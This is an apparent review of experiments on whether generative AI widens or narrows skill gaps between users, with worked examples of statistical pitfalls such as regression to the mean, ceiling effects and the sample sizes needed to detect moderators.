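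The gap depends just as much on the catch rates. If the two people caught the model's errors at the same rates as they answer questions correctly, 60% and 75%, they would score 88% and 92.5% with the 70% model, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 4.5. AI widens a gap only if stronger performers lead by much more in judging the model's answers than in the task itself.

### Business advice in Kenya

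*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as poultry farms and fast-food joints. The researchers gave about half the owners an adviser based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp about any business problem. The rest got a business training guide, which almost none seem to have used. Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the trial and four during the two months after it began, and 97% completed all four of the later surveys.

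The AI adviser's average effect was close to zero. The largest estimate was 0.05 SD, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser made owners in the weaker half do nearly 10% worse, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

The evidence for harm to weaker businesses is stronger than the evidence for benefit to stronger ones. In the 2024 version, the interval for the weaker half ran from −0.15 to −0.03 SD, while the interval for the stronger half included zero (−0.02 to 0.38 SD). The difference between the halves was 0.27 SD (p = 0.013) in that version and over 0.20 SD in the published one. Otis and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance, so they did not find it by trying one moderator after another. They had also planned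 to compare men with women and previous ChatGPT users with newcomers, and found no difference in either comparison.

Weaker and stronger owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and the adviser gave them similar suggestions, about two dozen each on average. The researchers trained an algorithm to tell from an owner's messages whether they were in the weaker or stronger half, and it did no better than guessing.

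Weaker and stronger owners acted on different advice. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the adviser. Stronger owners with the adviser described more specific changes, such as stocking a detergent that car-wash customers wanted or renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe.

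This fits the error-catching account. For a shop owner, catching an error means seeing that a sensible-sounding suggestion doesn't suit the shop. But Otis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the results, and didn't show that the discounts caused the losses. Stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out good suggestions, and the trial can't separate the effect of money from that of better judgment.

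### Debates and exams

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) describes a debating competition among 142 undergraduates in Spain in the spring of 2023. Everyone debated once without AI. Half then got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for their remaining debates, while the others could use only conventional internet sources. Expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment marked the recordings out of 50.

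Students with ChatGPT scored 0.15 SD higher on average, but the difference could easily be chance, since the trial was only large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.4 SD or more. Among students with merit scholarships, those with ChatGPT scored 33.8 and those without it 30.2. Among the other students, the scores were 31.0 and 30.5.

The scholarship comparison is fragile. Only about 21 students held scholarships, roughly 9 with ChatGPT and 12 without. After further statistical controls, the difference between scholarship holders' and other students' gains was 3.1 points with a standard error of 1.7, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Without ChatGPT, scholarship holders debated no better than other students, so the scholarship measured something other than debating skill.

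Splitting the students by their scores in the first debate is more informative, because it includes all of them and uses a measure of the relevant skill. The better half gained 2.4 points from ChatGPT, or about half a standard deviation, and the other half gained nothing.

Roldán-Monés suggests that AI helps stronger people more than weaker ones when the task doesn't let them simply paste its answer. In a debate, for example, they have to choose arguments, present them aloud and answer an opponent. The judges' marks give this idea some support. With ChatGPT, scholarship students did much better on the credibility of their evidence and on refuting opponents, while the others improved only in clarity. Chatbots of that time were known to invent references, so students who could recognise bad evidence had an advantage. But we can't tell from the marks what students asked ChatGPT or which of its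 errors they caught.

Preparation may matter even when an answer is easy to copy. In *Students’ Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams*, two cohorts on a graduate statistics course each had access to AI in one of their two midterms. Access was associated with higher scores only among adequately prepared students.

The widely cited study of materials scientists attributed to Aidan Toner-Rodgers is not evidence on this question, because MIT disavowed it in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025).

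### An error that many users missed

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals, whose data science experience varied, work with an AI agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions said so.

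When the researchers had the agent do the task alone, it made up a substitute for the missing information from some of the variables in the data, then trained a model to predict that substitute from the same variables. The model seemed to be more than 90% accurate, but the reasoning was circular. Fifteen of the 20 participants presented a trained model, and 11 of those models contained this error.

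Experts more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, while novices more often left important decisions to the agent. People who delegated more work completed more of the task but were also more likely to hand in an invalid solution. A grader who rewarded completeness would therefore see more benefit from delegating than one who checked the logic.

All 20 participants had AI, so the study can't show whether the agent widened the gap between novices and experts. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses. The study does show that a fairly recent model can produce polished work with a fundamental flaw that many users miss.

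### Testing whether competence with AI predicts gains

The experts in that study used their knowledge of data science to question the agent. If skill at using AI is distinct from domain skill, it should also predict who gains among people who know the subject equally well. Anand and Idan report such a result in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*.

Researchers asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final test, and the control group averaged 48%.

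Students' gains from ChatGPT depended on what Anand and Idan call "AI interaction competence", which is much the same as AI-use skill, but not detectably on their grades (p = 0.59) or on what they already knew (p = 0.2). Students with little prior knowledge gained more than others, but only if their AI interaction competence was high.

It is unclear how the researchers measured competence. In their methods, they list it among the things students rated themselves on before the trial. In their results, they write that they inferred it from behaviour, not from self-ratings, but they describe no test. If they judged competence from how students used ChatGPT during the trial, they would have had no equivalent measure for the control group. Students might also have looked more competent because they were learning well.

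If students rated themselves, the measure reflects how skilled they believed they were. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review, combined three comparisons between people's ratings of their own AI skills or knowledge and their scores on objective tests. The correlation was 0.055, and its interval included zero. All three comparisons came from one research programme, so the true correlation could well be higher, but they give no reason to treat a self-rating as a test score. Self-ratings are still the norm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which test performance.

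A self-rating might still predict gains. Students who rated themselves highly may have practised more with chatbots or been more willing to keep asking questions. That would make the rating useful for planning a trial, even if skill didn't cause the gains.

The groups were also small. Twenty people dropped out of the control group and nine out of the ChatGPT group, which left 150. Anand and Idan don't report how many of them had high or low competence, or how much more the competent ones gained. If the 150 were split evenly by competence and access to ChatGPT, each of the four groups would have 37 or 38 people. Without adjusting for the pretest, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in how much ChatGPT helped more and less competent students only if that difference was about 0.9 SD, nearly three times ChatGPT's average effect. The results for grades and prior knowledge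 are therefore weak evidence that neither matters. The uneven dropout adds uncertainty because the students who stayed in the two groups may have differed in motivation.

The trial also tested, by random assignment, whether guidance can make up for low AI-use skill. Some novices in the ChatGPT group got a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. They averaged 45% on the final test, with an SD of 14 points, compared with 38% and an SD of 22 points for novices who had ChatGPT alone. Students with low competence seemed to benefit most. These differences could be chance (p was between 0.05 and 0.10), but they suggest that the same model may produce a wide or a narrow gap between students depending on how much guidance they get with it. An extra hour of study per day made no difference.

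Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, studied 36 students on a graduate data science course, all of whom could use Google's Gemini for their homework. When the students had plenty of time, technical experience predicted their marks and self-reported familiarity with language models did not, which is nearly the opposite of what Anand and Idan found. Because every student had AI for this homework, we can't tell from the marks who gained most from it.

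Riedl and Weidmann's experiment provides better evidence that using AI is a separate skill. They measured how well people actually solved problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were only moderately correlated.

### Knowing when to trust yourself

Using AI well depends partly on knowing whether to trust its judgment or your own. Being well calibrated, meaning that your confidence matches your accuracy, should help with this. Someone who is 80% sure of their answers on average but gets only 65% right is overconfident by 15 points. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured people's calibration in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*.

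Caplin and colleagues showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate, while the other 239 never saw one. The researchers used the photographs that everyone judged without AI to measure each person's accuracy and calibration.

On the remaining photographs, AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from an average of 65.5%. People who were less accurate alone gained more, but so did people who were better calibrated. These are the gains that the researchers' statistical model predicts, in percentage points, for people one SD above or below average on each trait:

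| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate alone | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| More accurate alone | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The people who gained most were those who weren't good at the task and knew it.

About 80% of participants were overconfident when they worked alone. The AI was more accurate than 94% of people, yet 68% of those who saw its estimates did worse than if they had always copied them. Overconfident people lost most on photographs where the AI was right, and underconfident people lost most on those where it was wrong. Not overriding the AI's correct answers was therefore an important part of using it well in this experiment.

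AI narrowed the gap between participants at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the least accurate people also tended to judge their own accuracy worst. That estimate assumes that improving people's calibration would have the same effect as existing differences in calibration between people, which the study did not test. The task was also much simpler than most work with AI, since participants saw a single number and did not have to write any questions.

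### When gaps widen

Whether AI widens or narrows the gap between stronger and weaker performers seems to depend partly on how easily users can check its output. Even a beginning programmer can catch many errors if a test shows whether the code works, but a shop owner may not find out for weeks that a price cut was a mistake. Checking also takes time. In the data science course, Ma and colleagues found signs that the advantage of technical experience disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because experienced students had less chance to use what they knew.

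Whether AI helps stronger performers most also depends on how open-ended the task is. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), by the researchers who ran the Kenyan trial, argues that people can often use AI's output on a narrow task with little change, which helps less skilled users. Running a business, by contrast, requires deciding which problem to tackle and which suggestions to follow. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes a similar distinction in a theoretical model, where tools such as AI replace skill at carrying out work but may or may not make good judgment more valuable.

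An open-ended task may not be enough on its own to widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers. When Procter & Gamble staff had to come up with new product ideas, AI helped those less familiar with such work about as much as it helped the others.

Who gains most also depends on whether the model can do the whole task. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people gained more from the assistant, although *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that more educated people used it somewhat more effectively. Most users pasted in the assistant's text, so they needed little skill to benefit. By contrast, ChatGPT could give a debater arguments but couldn't deliver them, and the AI adviser in the Kenyan study couldn't run a shop.

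These conditions tend to occur together. The Kenyan owners had an open-ended problem, no quick way to check the advice and a model that could do only part of the job, so the trial can't show which of these mattered most. Researchers could find out by changing one condition at a time, for example by giving half of the AI users a tool that tests the model's answers.

The Kenyan and debating trials used models from 2023, and newer models can do a much larger share of many tasks. Under the error-catching rule, the gap on single questions can't exceed the model's error rate, so it is at most 10 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time.

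A model that narrows the gap between two people on single questions can widen it on long tasks, where one uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Suppose the two people from the first example attempt a task with ten steps and must get every step right. Working alone, they get each step right 60% and 75% of the time, so they would complete the task about 1% and 6% of the time. With a model that is right on 90% of steps and the same catch rates as before, they would complete it 39% and 82% of the time. The model reduced the gap on single questions from 15 points to 7, but it would increase the gap on the ten-step task from 5 points to 43.

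## How gaps can appear to narrow or widen through measurement alone

The gap between weaker and stronger performers can seem to shrink or grow because of how researchers measure it, even when AI helps everyone equally.

### Low scores that rise on their own

Every test score reflects both skill and luck. People who do very badly on a test tend to be less skilled than average, but most have also had bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Their average score rises on a similar test later, while the average of the top scorers falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

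If the two tests have the same mean and spread, the expected second score is:

mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Suppose the mean is 50, the correlation is 0.5 and AI adds exactly 8 points to everyone's second score:

| First score | Second score without AI | Second score with AI | Before-and-after change with AI | Difference between arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 53 | +13 | +8 |
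| 60 | 55 | 63 | +3 | +8 |

In a before-and-after comparison, AI appears to help weaker people four times as much as stronger ones. A randomised control group prevents this mistake because the effect of luck on first scores fades equally in both arms. But researchers have to compare the arms within each skill group, for example by comparing low scorers who have AI with low scorers who don't.

A control group also removes the effect of ordinary learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), the control group's share of correct test answers rose from 30.6% to 56.3%, and access to AI added a further 7.2 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the AI group alone would have put AI's effect at about 33 points.

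Regression to the mean is sometimes small. *Generative AI in Action* sorted Alibaba's customer-service workers into fifths by their average customer rating before the trial, then estimated the assistant's effect in each fifth against a randomised control group. Among workers with the assistant, ratings in the weakest fifth rose by 0.80 points, close to the estimated effect of 0.81. The weakest workers in the control group therefore apparently hardly improved, probably because an average over four weeks of chats is much less affected by luck than a single test. Ratings in the strongest fifth fell by 0.16 with the assistant, but the estimated effect was −0.28, so a before-and-after comparison would have missed nearly half of the harm.

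Even with a control group, a noisy pretest can hide part of a real difference in how much AI helps less skilled and more skilled people. Suppose AI adds 12 points for less skilled people and 4 for more skilled people, but luck on the pretest puts a quarter of each group in the wrong half. AI then adds 10 points on average in the lower half and 6 in the upper half, so a true difference of 8 points looks like 4.

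### Using one score twice

In a within-person trial, if each person's score without AI is used both to measure their skill and to calculate their gain, bad luck without AI makes someone look both less skilled and more helped by AI. If the scores with and without AI have the same spread, the correlation between the score without AI and the gain is −0.71 even when the two scores are uncorrelated.

*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study of storytelling by primary school children, had this problem. Each child made up one story with an AI system that suggested keywords and drew pictures, and another with a paper storyboard. Five experts rated the stories from 1 to 5. Among the 38 children who finished both, the third of children whose storyboard stories were rated lowest scored 0.81 points higher with AI, while the third rated highest scored 0.29 points lower.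 The correlation between storyboard score and gain with AI was −0.73, and the quality gap narrowed by 83.5%.

The researchers recognised the problem and ran several checks. In one, they used some raters to measure children's starting level and the others to measure their gains. The correlation weakened only to about −0.63, so the raters' errors didn't explain the pattern. But this check can't remove the effect of a child's own luck, such as happening to have a good idea for the storyboard, because every rater saw the same story from that child.

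Fan and colleagues also found that each extra point on the storyboard story predicted only 0.24 extra points on the AI story. This doesn't settle the matter either, since regression to the mean alone would produce a figure below 1. They acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation without an independent pretest.

A second storyboard story from each child would have shown how much of the narrowing came from AI. If a child's two storyboard stories had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would have halved without AI, and AI would have removed about two thirds of what remained. If the correlation was only 0.2, AI would have narrowed the gap very little. The children's ratings of their own writing ability are somewhat better evidence, because they aren't used to calculate the gain. Children who rated themselves lower gained more, but the correlation was only −0.34.

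### Ceilings, floors and pass marks

A test can also miss part of a gain. In this invented example, AI improves three people's work by 20 points each, but the top mark is 100 and the pass mark is 60:

| | Quality of work | Mark out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 → 40 | 20 → 40 | Fail → fail |
| Trained | 50 → 70 | 50 → 70 | Fail → pass |
| Expert | 90 → 110 | 90 → 100 | Pass → pass |

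The cap on marks makes the expert's gain look half as large as the others'. If the researchers record only who passed, the trained person alone seems to have gained. A trial of novices and trained people would then suggest that AI widens gaps, while a trial of trained people and experts would suggest that it narrows them.

Riedl and Weidmann say that less able people gained more in their experiment partly because of a ceiling effect, since the best performers had few wrong answers left to correct. On very hard tasks, floор effects are a bigger problem. When nearly everyone scores zero, as in the comparison of Beam with Kimi, AI may bring many people closer to success without changing their scores.

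A ceiling on scores can reflect a real limit of the task instead of a fault in the test. If an expert already solves a customer's problem as well as anyone could, AI can't improve the solution. Researchers therefore need to know whether a participant with the top score could not have done better work or only ran out of harder questions.

### Who gained more depends on the scale

Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10% to 25% and experts' from 60% to 80%. There are at least four reasonable ways to compare the gains:

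| Measure | Novices | Experts | Who gained more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +15 | +20 | Experts |
| Success rate multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.33 | Novices |
| Odds multiplied by | 3.0 | 2.67 | Novices |
| Share of failures removed | 17% | 50% | Experts |

(The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices' odds rise from 10/90 to 25/75, which is three times as high.)

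All four rows are correct, but each suits a different question. Percentage points show how many more people will succeed with AI, which here is 15 more per 100 novices and 20 more per 100 experts.

Researchers may choose a scale without meaning to. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, compares odds, so in this example it would show a larger effect for novices even though AI adds more successes among experts. Uri Simonsohn warned in 2017 on the research-methods blog Data Colada that an interaction in such a model can have the opposite sign to the interaction in the outcome itself.

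The results of the education experiment in Argentina are more consistent, but the size of the difference still depends on the scale. AI raised the share of people who found the cause of the business problem by 34.6 points in the less educated group and 23.4 points in the more educated group, and it multiplied the odds of finding it by 5.4 and 4.0. But it removed similar shares of failures in the two groups, 69% and 66%. If AI removes two thirds of the failures in both groups, the gap in success rates has to shrink, because the weaker group has more failures to remove. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also found similar narrowing in the marks for writing (0.38 SD) and for content (0.39 SD), so the result doesn't depend on better prose alone.

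Measuring gains in standard deviations (SD) can also change the apparent gap. If novices' scores have an SD of 20 and experts' an SD of 10, a gain of 5 points is 0.25 SD for novices and 0.5 SD for experts. This affects meta-analyses, which need a common unit to combine different tests. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* combined 141 effects from 44 studies and found that people using AI did 0.54 SD better on creative tasks than people working alone, with a larger benefit for non-experts than for experts. Part of that difference could come from how much scores vary within each group, or from the tasks researchers gave them. The meta-analysis also found signs of possible publication bias.

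How much a gap appears to narrow depends on whether the spread in ability is measured as variance or standard deviation (SD). Riedl and Weidmann report that the gap shrank by 59%, which is the fall in the variance of ability, from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI. The SD fell by only 35%, and the distance between a strong and a weak performer changes in line with the SD.

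### Patterns a trial cannot tell apart

Even a perfect measure leaves a deeper problem, because a two-arm trial shows each person's score either with AI or without it. Suppose a very large trial finds that scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 are equally common without AI, and scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90 are equally common with it. At least three patterns of individual effects fit these results:

| Score without AI | Same gain for all | Ranking reversed | One big winner |
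|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | → 30 (+10) | → 90 (+70) | → 90 (+70) |
| 40 | → 50 (+10) | → 70 (+30) | → 30 (−10) |
| 60 | → 70 (+10) | → 50 (−10) | → 50 (−10) |
| 80 | → 90 (+10) | → 30 (−50) | → 70 (−10) |

The average gain is 10 points in every case, but AI harms none, half or three quarters of the people. A bigger trial wouldn't show which is true, since it would only measure the same two sets of scores more precisely.

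Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) showed in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* that even an ideal experiment generally reveals only a programme's average effect, not the median effect or how the effects are distributed. The exception is when everybody responds identically, which researchers can assume but usually can't confirm.

The two sets of scores do limit how much individual effects can vary. In the example, the SD of these effects must lie between 0, when everyone gains equally, and about 45 points, when the ranking reverses. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, found that such limits are not very informative in practice. In their study of women's earnings in a job training trial, they got plausible results only by assuming that people who would do well with the programme would mostly also do well without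 it.

That assumption seems reasonable for many uses of AI, and it makes a complete reversal of the ranking unlikely. But it is less plausible when the AI does most of the task, since skill without AI may then have little to do with the result.

Researchers can learn more about groups than about individuals. In *Heterogeneous Impacts in PROGRESA*, Djebbari and Smith studied a trial of cash payments to poor families in Mexico. They found strong evidence that the effects differed between subgroups, but only modest evidence of further differences within them.

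### What the spread of scores can show

If the spread differs between the arms by more than chance would explain, this shows that AI affected people differently. Equal spreads don't show that AI affected everyone the same way, since even reversing the ranking in the example leaves the spread unchanged.

The SD of individual effects must be at least the difference between the two arms' SDs and at most their sum. The Boston Consulting Group consultants' scores had an SD of 0.45 without AI and 0.61 with GPT-4 alone, so the SD of individual effects was between 0.16 and 1.06 points, ignoring sampling error. The average gain was 1.3 points. If the effects were normally distributed, an SD of 0.16 would mean that practically everyone gained, while an SD of 1.06 would mean that about one consultant in nine did worse with GPT-4.

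We can infer more from a smaller spread with AI than from a larger one. For the spread to shrink, people who would have scored low without AI must on average gain more than people who would have scored high. But those low scores may come from bad luck as well as low skill. If AI made everyone's work more consistent, it would reduce the spread even if skilled and unskilled people gained equally. A ceiling on scores would also reduce it. When the spread grows, stronger people may have gained more, or gains may have varied for reasons unrelated to skill.

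Whether gaps between participants appear to narrow also depends on the scale. If AI cuts everyone's working time by 20%, the standard deviation of time in hours also falls by 20%, but the standard deviation of log time stays the same.

Comparing spreads also takes a lot of people. If scores follow a bell curve, a trial needs about 240 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that one arm's SD is 20% larger than the other's.

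### The price of comparing two groups

Measuring a moderator before the trial gives a more direct answer, but testing it usually takes many more people than estimating the average effect. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. With *N* people split equally between two arms, and an SD of σ, the standard error of the average effect is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

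To compare AI's effect on novices with its effect on experts, researchers need four averages, each from a quarter of the people. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the difference in uplift between the groups is twice that of the average effect, so estimating the difference as precisely takes four times as many people. If the difference is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes sixteen times as many.

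Suppose half of the participants are novices and half are experts, and the average effect is 0.5 SD, which a trial of 126 people has an 80% chance of detecting. The total needed to detect the difference between the groups varies enormously:

| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Difference | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 SD | 0 | 1.0 SD | 126 |
| 0.75 SD | 0.25 SD | 0.5 SD | 504 |
| 0.625 SD | 0.375 SD | 0.25 SD | 2,016 |

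Researchers can therefore find a moderator with relatively few participants if AI helps only one group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a multiplier of about four, which is right for the middle row but much too low for the last row.

Researchers who already know AI's effect on novices may want to add experts. They would then compare the effect on experts with the effect on novices rather than with the average, and would again need a large sample. According to a calculation on Data Colada, if 100 people were enough to detect an effect in one group, it takes 800 people across the two groups to show that the effect is 70% smaller in the other.

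With 126 people, a trial would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference in the last row. Gelman points out that estimates that reach significance in this situation are, on average, more than three times too large. A small trial that reports a large moderator effect may therefore be more misleading than one that reports none.

A small trial that finds no moderator is only weak evidence that none exists. With 126 people, the 95% interval around the difference between the groups' gains extends about 0.7 SD in each direction. Even if novices and experts appear to gain equally, the true effects could be 0.85 SD for novices and 0.15 SD for experts. Null results from the 153-person biology trial by Hong and colleagues call for the same caution.

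Riedl and Weidmann tested whether some people gained unusually much from AI on harder questions and others on easier ones, and found no sign of it. This null result is more useful because they also used simulations to check what they could have detected. They would have had at least an 80% chance of finding such differences if the variance of those differences exceeded 16% of the variance in people's general boost from AI.

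Within-person designs need far fewer participants for these comparisons. If scores with and without AI correlate at 0.7, about 80 people would be enough for the middle row of the table, instead of 504. The smaller sample is enough only if the researchers measure skill separately, to avoid the problem in the storytelling study.

### What would make a claim convincing

To claim that a gap has narrowed or widened, researchers most need a pretest separate from the scores they use to calculate the gain. Luck should affect the pretest as little as possible, so several tasks or weeks of records are better than one task.

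Researchers should also register their moderators, and how they will split them, before seeing any results, as Otis and colleagues did in Kenya. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends testing the difference between groups directly, rather than testing each group separately, and openly acknowledging when the trial is too small.

The task needs to leave room for the most skilled participants to improve and for the least skilled to make visible progress. A pilot can show whether scores bunch at either end of the scale. The guidelines also recommend reporting effects in original and standardised units, and a claim that a gap narrowed or widened is stronger if both show the same direction. For yes-or-no outcomes, publishing the success rate for each group in each arm lets readers calculate any measure they need.

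The Alibaba experiment does well on several of these points, with a long baseline, a randomised control group and several outcomes. Regression to the mean can't easily explain why the gap in customer ratings narrowed. But the other outcomes show different patterns. The assistant reduced the time workers took to identify a customer's issue by 6.4% in the weakest fifth, 10.9% in the middle fifth and 3.9% in the strongest. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back within three days, except in the strongest fifth, where they came back slightly more often. The assistant narrowed the gap in customer satisfaction, but there is much less evidence that it made weaker workers better at solving customers' problems.

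## How differences between models compare with differences between users

Results would depend only on the AI model if everyone handed in its answer unchanged, and only on the person if everyone ignored the model. Trials that randomly assign people to different models show where real users fall between these extremes.

### Separating the person, the model and the question

Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The data come from *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman's collection of human and AI answers to 396 questions.

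People got different questions, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. Someone who got two out of three hard questions right may be better than someone who got three easy ones right. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by placing people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

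Ability and difficulty are measured in units called logits. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if their ability is one logit higher and 88% if it is two logits higher.

For answers given with AI, Riedl and Weidmann split ability into two parts:

ability with AI = person's skill at working with AI + model's contribution

Three questions alone give little information about any one person's ability, so the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average. It can estimate how widely ability varies in the group, but it can't reliably rank individuals.

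On their own, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and Llama 39%. When people used the models, this gap of 32 percentage points shrank to about six. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 points and Llama by an estimated 16, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

Llama's result is surprising because people working alone got 55.5% right. Under the blending rule, mixing their answers with a worse model's should have lowered their scores. Users also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone. They may have known which of its answers to distrust, or found useful steps in an explanation that reached the wrong answer.

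Differences between users were much larger than the difference between the models. Users' ability with AI had an SD of 0.76 logits (variance 0.58). On a question that an average user gets right 75% of the time, a user one SD above average would succeed about 87% of the time and a user one SD below average about 58%.

By a rough calculation, the model accounts for about 4% to 16% of the variance in participants' ability with AI, and differences between users account for the rest. A gap of six to eight points between the models corresponds to about 0.3 to 0.6 logits, depending on how much the questions vary in difficulty. With half of the participants on each model, the variance due to the model is the square of half that gap, or 0.15² to 0.3², out of a total of 0.58.

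Good users seem to do better partly because they work out what the model knows. Riedl and Weidmann used a language model to rate people's prompts for signs of this. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not detectably better alone. This doesn't prove that thinking about the model's knowledge caused the better results, since a clear prompt could earn a high rating and get a good answer whatever the user was thinking.

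### A better model and better prompts

Users can also enlarge the difference between two models. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote their prompts. Everyone made at least ten attempts, and software measured how closely each image matched the target.

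People using DALL-E 3 produced images that were 0.19 SD closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from the different prompts that DALL-E 3 users wrote, which were 24% longer on average and more often built on an earlier attempt.

The longer prompts that people wrote for the new model gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. People had adapted their prompts to what the new model could do, so testing both models with the old prompts would have missed half of the difference between them.

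In the quiz, by contrast, users narrowed the gap between the models. One likely reason is that people can answer a physics question themselves when the model fails, but most can't produce the picture without the image generator.

### Professionals with thirteen models

Measuring how steadily results improve as models improve requires comparing more than two models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. Merali measured each model's scale by its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it.

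Each tenfold increase in training compute cut translation time by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 SD. Access to any of the models raised grades by an average of 0.14 SD, which could be due to chance. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute can exceed the average gain from access if the weaker models help very little.

Even so, training compute explained only 2.4% of the variance in grades. The language and the text together explained another 46%. The remaining half or so came from differences between translators, luck and anything about the models other than training compute.

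All the translators first translated a text without AI. Among those slower than the median on that text, a tenfold increase in compute cut translation time by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% among the faster ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the published analysis seems to treat each translator's five later texts as independent, which would overstate the certainty. Speed is also an imperfect measure of skill, since a fast translator may not produce good translations.

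In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, a later paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) tested 13 models with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. The main finding is that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. But this estimate includes the control group, which Merali coded as having zero months of progress, so it mixes the effect of a newer model with the effect of having any model at all.

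Among AI users, a tenfold increase in compute cut time by about 6%, with a 95% interval from a 16% decrease to a 6% increase. Before adjusting for the task, compute explained about 0.2% of the variance in log time.

On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 for quality, and people with AI averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. But when Merali submitted the models' own answers for grading, a tenfold increase in compute raised the grade by 0.51 points, and the best models scored around 6. Users improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' work worse.

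Participants could double their pay by scoring 5 or more, so many participants with the best models would have earned more by handing in the model's answer unedited. The interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute on assisted grades runs from −0.33 to 0.27 points, which is consistent with a modest improvement but not with one of 0.51. Users may have been overconfident in their own edits, or told the model less about the task than Merali did when testing it alone.

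### When a model's test scores don't carry over to its users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that users leave out important information. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name conditions that might explain it and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

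| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Whichever model they used, fewer than 34.5% of users named a relevant condition in their final answer. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. In choosing the level of care, the models' scores differed by up to 16 points when they worked alone, but the published test statistics imply that each model's users scored within about two points of the control group.

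Some of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message left out necessary information. More was lost afterwards because users often left relevant suggestions out of their final answers. Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with only 39% of those that users listed.

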